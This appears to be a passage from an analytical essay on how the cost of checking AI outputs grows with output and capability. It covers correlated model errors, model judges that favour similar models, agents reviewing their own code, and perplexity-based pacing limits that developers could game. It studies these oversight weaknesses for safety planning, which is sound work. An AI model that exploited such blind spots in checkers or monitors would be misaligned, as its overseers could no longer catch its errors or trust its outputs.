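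The same pattern appears in a wider range of programming tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

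Models' errors may also become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A developer therefore can't assume that a better checker's errors will be more independent of those of the model it checks.

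Shared errors distort scores when one model grades another. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its judge would answer 80% correctly, and both are wrong on 15%. They are then both right on 65%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge accepts another 9% and reports 74%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept another 5% and report the true 70%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges and 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Stopping a model from grading its own answers therefore isn't enough to prevent this bias.

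Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably select the right answer. Weak models may also have lowered the vote's score, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

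### What model checkers cost and catch

When models check other models' work, an expert often still makes the final decision, and the checker reduces the number of candidates the expert has to read. Nie and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with mathematical solutions. Their system has a model search each solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller pieces. The system then judges each proposed error 16 times and rejects the solution if any error seems serious enough. They compared this with asking the model 16 times whether the whole solution is valid.

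Experts don't want to lose the rare valid solution, so each method could reject at most 5% of those. If a share p of candidates is valid, and the checker rejects a share R of the invalid ones and F of the valid ones, then

expert reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

The table uses their measured rejection rates for gpt-oss-120b, and assumes that one candidate in 100 is valid and that F is 5% for every checker:

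| Checker | Invalid rejected, competition problems | Reviews needed | Invalid rejected, research problems | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 38.4% | 65 | 35.9% | 68 |
| Separate search and judgement | 70.4% | 32 | 58.0% | 45 |
| The same, with extra training for the judging step | 89.6% | 12 | 62.3% | 40 |

On a third set of problems, the system used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them to judge the proposed errors. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs about $1.90, roughly the same as a minute of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The savings would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested on. On the other hand, they deliberately used fairly weak models.

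As with Meta's RADAR, a filter lowers the exponent only if the share it handles keeps rising. To keep expert reviews constant while the number of candidates grows tenfold, the checker would have to pass a tenth of the share it passed before. Asking the same model more often won't achieve that. When the researchers increased the number of votes on whole solutions to as many as 64, the rejection rate levelled off, because extra votes measure the model's verdict more precisely but don't improve it.

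A different search procedure can find errors that repeated checks miss. Using stronger models, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined. OpenAI's own models had missed them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, the system found an error that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases don't show what share of errors the system finds, because nobody knows how many remain.

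Many companies use a less independent check, in which AI agents review code they wrote themselves. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on this kind of review. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies worry about their current review process.

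The agents haven't replaced human reviewers at most of these organisations, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking the flags removes false alarms but can't reveal errors the tool missed, and an agent seems especially likely to overlook its own mistakes. Most of the organisations would have trouble telling whether this happens, because only 22% of respondents said theirs tracks the defects that reach production.

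## Projecting oversight costs under stated assumptions

A simple projection can start from the formula

cost = c × n × s^b

where n is the number of outputs, s is the size of each one, b is the scaling exponent and c is the price of checking one output of size 1. Suppose n doubles and s quadruples. Total output grows eightfold, and the cost of checking all of it grows by a factor of 2 × 4^b. That is 8 if b = 1, 9.2 if b = 1.1 and 32 if b = 2. Relative to total output, the cost is unchanged at b = 1, 1.15 times as high at b = 1.1 and four times as high at b = 2. Software data puts project effort and human code review near the bottom of that range and proofs written by people near the top.

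The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. Each figure is the new cost divided by the old one.

| Scenario | b = 1 | b = 1.1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every output at the same price | 8 | 9.2 | 32 |
| Check every output at a tenth of the price | 0.8 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| Check a sample of fixed size | 4 | 4.6 | 16 |
| Check a sample, with a tolerated failure rate ten times lower | 40 | 46 | 160 |
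| Check every output, and miss a tenth as many of the bad ones | 80 | 92 | 320 |

A tenfold fall in price offsets one round of growth if b is 1 or 1.1. Without a further price cut, a second round of the same growth would raise the cost to 6.4 times the original at b = 1 and 102 times at b = 2. The price of human work may not fall at all. If people account for 20% of the cost and only machine checking becomes ten times cheaper, the overall price falls to 28% of the original. Even free machine checking couldn't bring it below 20%.

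Sampling removes n, the number of outputs, from the formula. By the rule of three, 300 sampled outputs without a failure support the same upper bound on the failure rate whether the model produced a thousand outputs or a million. But sampling doesn't catch bad outputs outside the sample. The sample must also grow with n if the developer wants to limit the total number of failures. If the number of outputs doubles, the failure rate must halve to keep the total the same, and showing that it has halved takes a sample twice as large. Checking a fixed share of outputs, such as 10%, takes less work than checking all of them, but the work still grows in proportion to n.

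In most of these scenarios, stricter requirements add more to the cost than growth does. When only a sample of outputs is checked, cutting the tolerated failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many checks. The last row assumes that it takes ten times the work on each output to miss a tenth as many bad ones, but nobody has measured that relationship for AI oversight.

### What could stand for size

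The formula requires a measure of size for which "twice as large" has a clear meaning, such as lines of code or pages of text. But forecasters usually want to know how costs will grow with a model's *capability*, which has no agreed unit. The next table shows how the cost would grow in about a year using different measures for s, with c and n fixed.

| Measure | Growth in the measure | b = 1 | b = 1.1 | b = 2 |
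|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, doubling every four months | 8-fold | 8 | 9.8 | 64 |
| Task length, doubling every seven months | 3.3-fold | 3.3 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Skill index, rising from 127 to 149 | 17% | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| Inverse of perplexity, at OpenAI's 2026 rate | 17% | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Inverse of perplexity, at OpenAI's 2022–2025 rate | 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Parameters, if developers only train the same model further | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

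The choice of measure matters at least as much as the exponent. At b = 1.1, the projected cost could stay level or rise almost tenfold, depending on the measure.

Task length in human hours is the best candidate because a 40-hour task really is five times as long as an 8-hour one, and because it is the easiest to compare with the hours reviewers have. But tasks of the same length can take very different amounts of checking. A mathematician might need ten minutes to read the statement of a theorem that took 40 hours to prove, and can leave checking the proof to a proof assistant. After a 40-hour search for security holes, a reviewer would have to repeat much of the search to be confident that it missed nothing.

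The skill index in the table is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 on it, and o3, released about a year later, scores 149. That is an increase of 17%, but the percentage depends on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the index's designers had set every score 100 points lower, the scores would be 27 and 49, an increase of 81%. Elo ratings have the same problem, because only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted result.

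An index can still be useful in a different formula. When Epoch AI compared measures of progress, it took the logarithm of METR's time horizons to put them on a roughly linear scale. That suggests adding points to an index is more like multiplying task length. If 20 points corresponded to a tenfold increase in length, a cost proportional to length would grow tenfold with every 20 points, so it would grow exponentially as the index rose. The index also doesn't rise at a steady rate. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

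### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the correct next tokens. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. The natural logarithm of perplexity, 0.69 in this case, is the model's pretraining loss, which developers track during the first and largest stage of training.

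*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests common limits that no developer would cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. OpenAI's leaders made a similar case a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to have safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence. In the formula, these limits would hold s down until better methods reduced c.

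OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models on code from its own code base that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, in just over five months.

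For most of the period, though, perplexity would have been a poor guide to how much work it takes to oversee models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is a 26-fold increase over 33 months. A forecaster who relied on perplexity would have expected the cost of checking each output to stay about the same, while one who relied on task length would have expected it to rise at least 26-fold.

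Reinforcement learning explains much of this gap. In this later stage of training, models learn to solve problems and write code by making attempts and receiving scores. Perplexity measures only the stage before it, pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, even though they scored 22 points apart on the skill index.

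Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focuses on this omission in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other measures would have to offset. A cap on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. During the cap, they could also keep looking for better training methods to use once it was lifted.

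Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could also game the measure. As an extreme example, a company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would give it infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. They also suspect that existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour a limit as one part of a wider agreement, because even a temporary slowdown would provide extra time.

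Perplexity measures confidence as well as accuracy, so it won't always favour the more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9% confident, while another answers 80% correctly and is always 80% confident. The first has a loss of 0.69 and the second 0.50, so the less accurate model looks better. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve in OpenAI's data is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data and changed how its models split text into tokens along the way.

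### From perplexity to checking effort

To turn perplexity into an oversight cost, a forecaster would need to know how much more checking a lower loss requires. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a theory that offers one possible link, in which an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The evidence from each token is, on average, the difference between the model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. If that difference halves, the judge must read about twice as much before deciding.

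This gives perplexity a natural connection to human effort, but the answer depends on the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data, which nobody knows. If it is 0.50, a model with a loss of 0.68 would take 2.3 times as much reading as GPT-4. If it is 0.67, the same model would take 24 times as much. Pachocki lists this uncertainty among the proposal's weaknesses. Telling a model's text from a person's is also a different task from finding mistakes in it.

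Liu's essay shows how badly such an extrapolation can go wrong. In January 2024, Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP, assuming that progress would come from training ever larger models in the same way. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) reports that an automated research system has since written a paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold of a conference workshop.

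### A model of scarce human verification

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu leave out size altogether in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their model compares two costs for each task in the economy:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how something turned out. It ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for an investment. Experience shortens the effective delay because an expert can often predict the outcome. A firm automates a task when automation costs less than human labour. It can afford to verify the task when verification costs less than a set budget, roughly what the task is worth.

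Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't directly change the cost of verifying any of them. More experienced experts might not lower that cost either. If an expert is twice as experienced but earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more. In the model, automating junior work also reduces the future supply of experts, since juniors learn by doing that work. As a result, firms can cheaply automate a growing set of tasks that they can't afford to verify.

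Both equations are assumed rather than fitted to data, and two of their premises make the outlook worse than it might be. First, the cost of verification includes the expert's time for the whole delay, because an undetected error remains a liability. That is reasonable for a medical treatment, but an expert who starts a week-long test can do something else until it finishes. Second, the model reclassifies any checking that becomes measurable, such as running a unit test, as ordinary execution. Human verification is then by definition whatever machines can't yet do, so it isn't surprising that it remains scarce. The open question is how much checking will be left for humans.

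Catalini and colleagues measure the danger as the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can afford to verify. This difference can be negative, which suggests safety, even when much of the agents' work goes unverified. For example, if agents can do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 70%, the two groups of tasks might overlap by only 30 percentage points, leaving half of what agents do unverified. The paper separately defines the share of tasks that are both automated and verifiable, which is more useful to estimate.

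### A model of longer outputs and rarer discoveries

The other formal treatment does include size. In *NOVA*, Salman Avestimehr, Ken Duffy and Muriel Médard study an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them and trains on the ones it accepts. They suggest a cost per check of

τ₀ × length^β, with β at least 1

which is the formula at the start of this section with β in place of b. They call it stylised and don't estimate β.

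The model is more informative about what happens when checking takes up most of the budget. The number of candidates a system can process is its budget divided by the cost of generating and checking one. With $1,000, a generation cost of 10 cents and a checking cost of $1.90, it can process 500 candidates. If generation were free, it could still process only 526. If candidates became four times as long and generation cost four times as much, the system could process 125 candidates if checking cost grew in proportion to length (β = 1), but only 32 if it grew with the square of length (β = 2).

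NOVA also gives a reason to make checking stricter over time. As a system exhausts the easy discoveries, a smaller share of its candidates is both valid and new, so false acceptances make up more of what it keeps. Suppose 1% of candidates are valid and new, half are invalid, and the checker accepts every valid one. Invalid candidates then stay below 10% of new acceptances only if the checker accepts at most 0.22% of them. If only 0.1% of candidates are valid and new, that limit falls to 0.022%.

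To connect strictness with cost, the paper assumes that the false-acceptance rate is inversely proportional to the a-th power of the computing spent on each check. If a = 1, a tenfold stricter limit takes ten times the computing per candidate. The system also needs ten times as many candidates for each discovery, so checking costs per discovery rise 100-fold even if candidates stay the same length. If a = 0.5, they rise 1,000-fold. The value of a therefore matters as much as the length exponent, except for formal proofs, which don't have this problem. The paper doesn't measure either exponent.

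These calculations assume that the system checks every candidate. It could instead rank candidates and check only the best ones, but according to the paper, the savings would depend on how well the ranking picks out valid candidates.

### Testing the pessimistic argument

A pessimist might argue that checking costs grow faster than output while human hours stay fixed, so people will end up checking almost nothing.

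The premise that costs grow faster than output is well supported only for proofs written by people, and AI agents now write many proofs. For code review, labour grew about as fast as the amount of code. But the pessimistic case hardly depends on this premise, because growth in output accounts for most of the fall in the share people can check. If output grows eightfold and human hours stay the same, people can check 12.5% of it as carefully as before if costs grow in proportion to output (b = 1), 11% if b = 1.1, and 3% if b = 2.

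Assuming that human hours stay fixed is reasonable for a few months, but not for several years. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study increased review labour by 43% after adopting agents. Hiring and training could add more labour, though slowly. Even a company that doubled its reviewers every year would fall behind if its output grew eightfold.

Ma argues that better AI alone won't fix the imbalance between producing papers and checking them. A scientific community can filter out bad papers only while the effort of checking each one, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within its capacity. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, whereas someone has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. But a generator also has to run once for every paper, and anyone with the compute to run a million generators can usually run a million automated checks,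 so the imbalance lasts only where people do the checking. Ma also argues that paper mills can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become. That is a serious problem for journals, but less so for a developer that checks its own model.

### Testing the optimistic argument

Optimists can point to cheaper checkers, work that divides into modules, and proofs that people can reuse.

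A model can check a mathematical solution for about the price of a minute of an expert's time. But the checker can miss mistakes that it would have made too, and people still have to deal with what it flags. If it lets through twice as many bad outputs, part of the apparent saving comes from worse oversight.

Dividing work into modules that barely affect each other can bring b down to about 1 but no lower, so the work of checking still grows at least linearly. Ma proposes dividing research papers similarly, into "blueprints" that list each claim with its evidence and assumptions so that a reader can check one claim at a time. If a blueprint takes an author five hours to write and saves each reader an hour, it takes five careful readers to make up for the time spent writing it. Few AI agent outputs get that many, so a developer would need the agent to write the blueprint cheaply, and someone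 would have to confirm that it left nothing out. Ma has built a prototype, but the savings are still a hypothesis.

Reusable proofs can do better for some properties. Once engineers have proved that a restricted environment blocks network access, the proof covers any number of actions by an agent. The work needed for the proof doesn't depend on n or on the capability of the model inside. Engineers have to redo this work whenever they change the environment, and the proof doesn't establish that any of the permitted actions are wise. Reusable proofs are the strongest part of the optimistic argument, but they apply to only a limited range of harms.

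### The parameter that decides between them

Both arguments depend on how quickly human checking can become a smaller share of all checking. Let W be the total amount of checking work, n × s^b, and suppose the human share falls as W^(−k). The hours that people spend then grow as

human hours ∝ W^(1−k)

If k = 0, people always do the same share and their hours grow as fast as the total. If k = 1, their hours stay constant however much the models produce. The table assumes 100 times as many outputs, each ten times as large:

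| k | Growth in human hours at b = 1 | Growth in human hours at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.9 | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | none | none |

With k = 0, no plausible increase in staff would be enough even at b = 1, while with k = 0.9 it hardly matters whether b is 1 or 2. Which of the two arguments holds therefore depends on k, but only if the share of bad outputs that get through stays the same, because a developer can always raise k by telling people to review less.

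The existing evidence gives very different values of k. Among the firms Chen and Stratton studied, human review labour grew about as fast as the amount of code, so k was close to 0 even though most firms had AI review tools. In formal verification, the work of writing proofs by hand grows roughly with the square of size, while the specification grows in proportion to size. If machines took over all the proof work and people only read the specification, k would be about 0.5. The theory of debate between models implies a k of 1 once a model is in use, under assumptions that nobody has yet shown to hold for real models.

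Filters such as Meta's RADAR leave k at 0 unless the share of changes they handle keeps rising. To estimate k, a developer would have to record human hours and total output over a period of large growth. It would also have to insert known faults regularly to confirm that its reviewers and checkers still catch as many.
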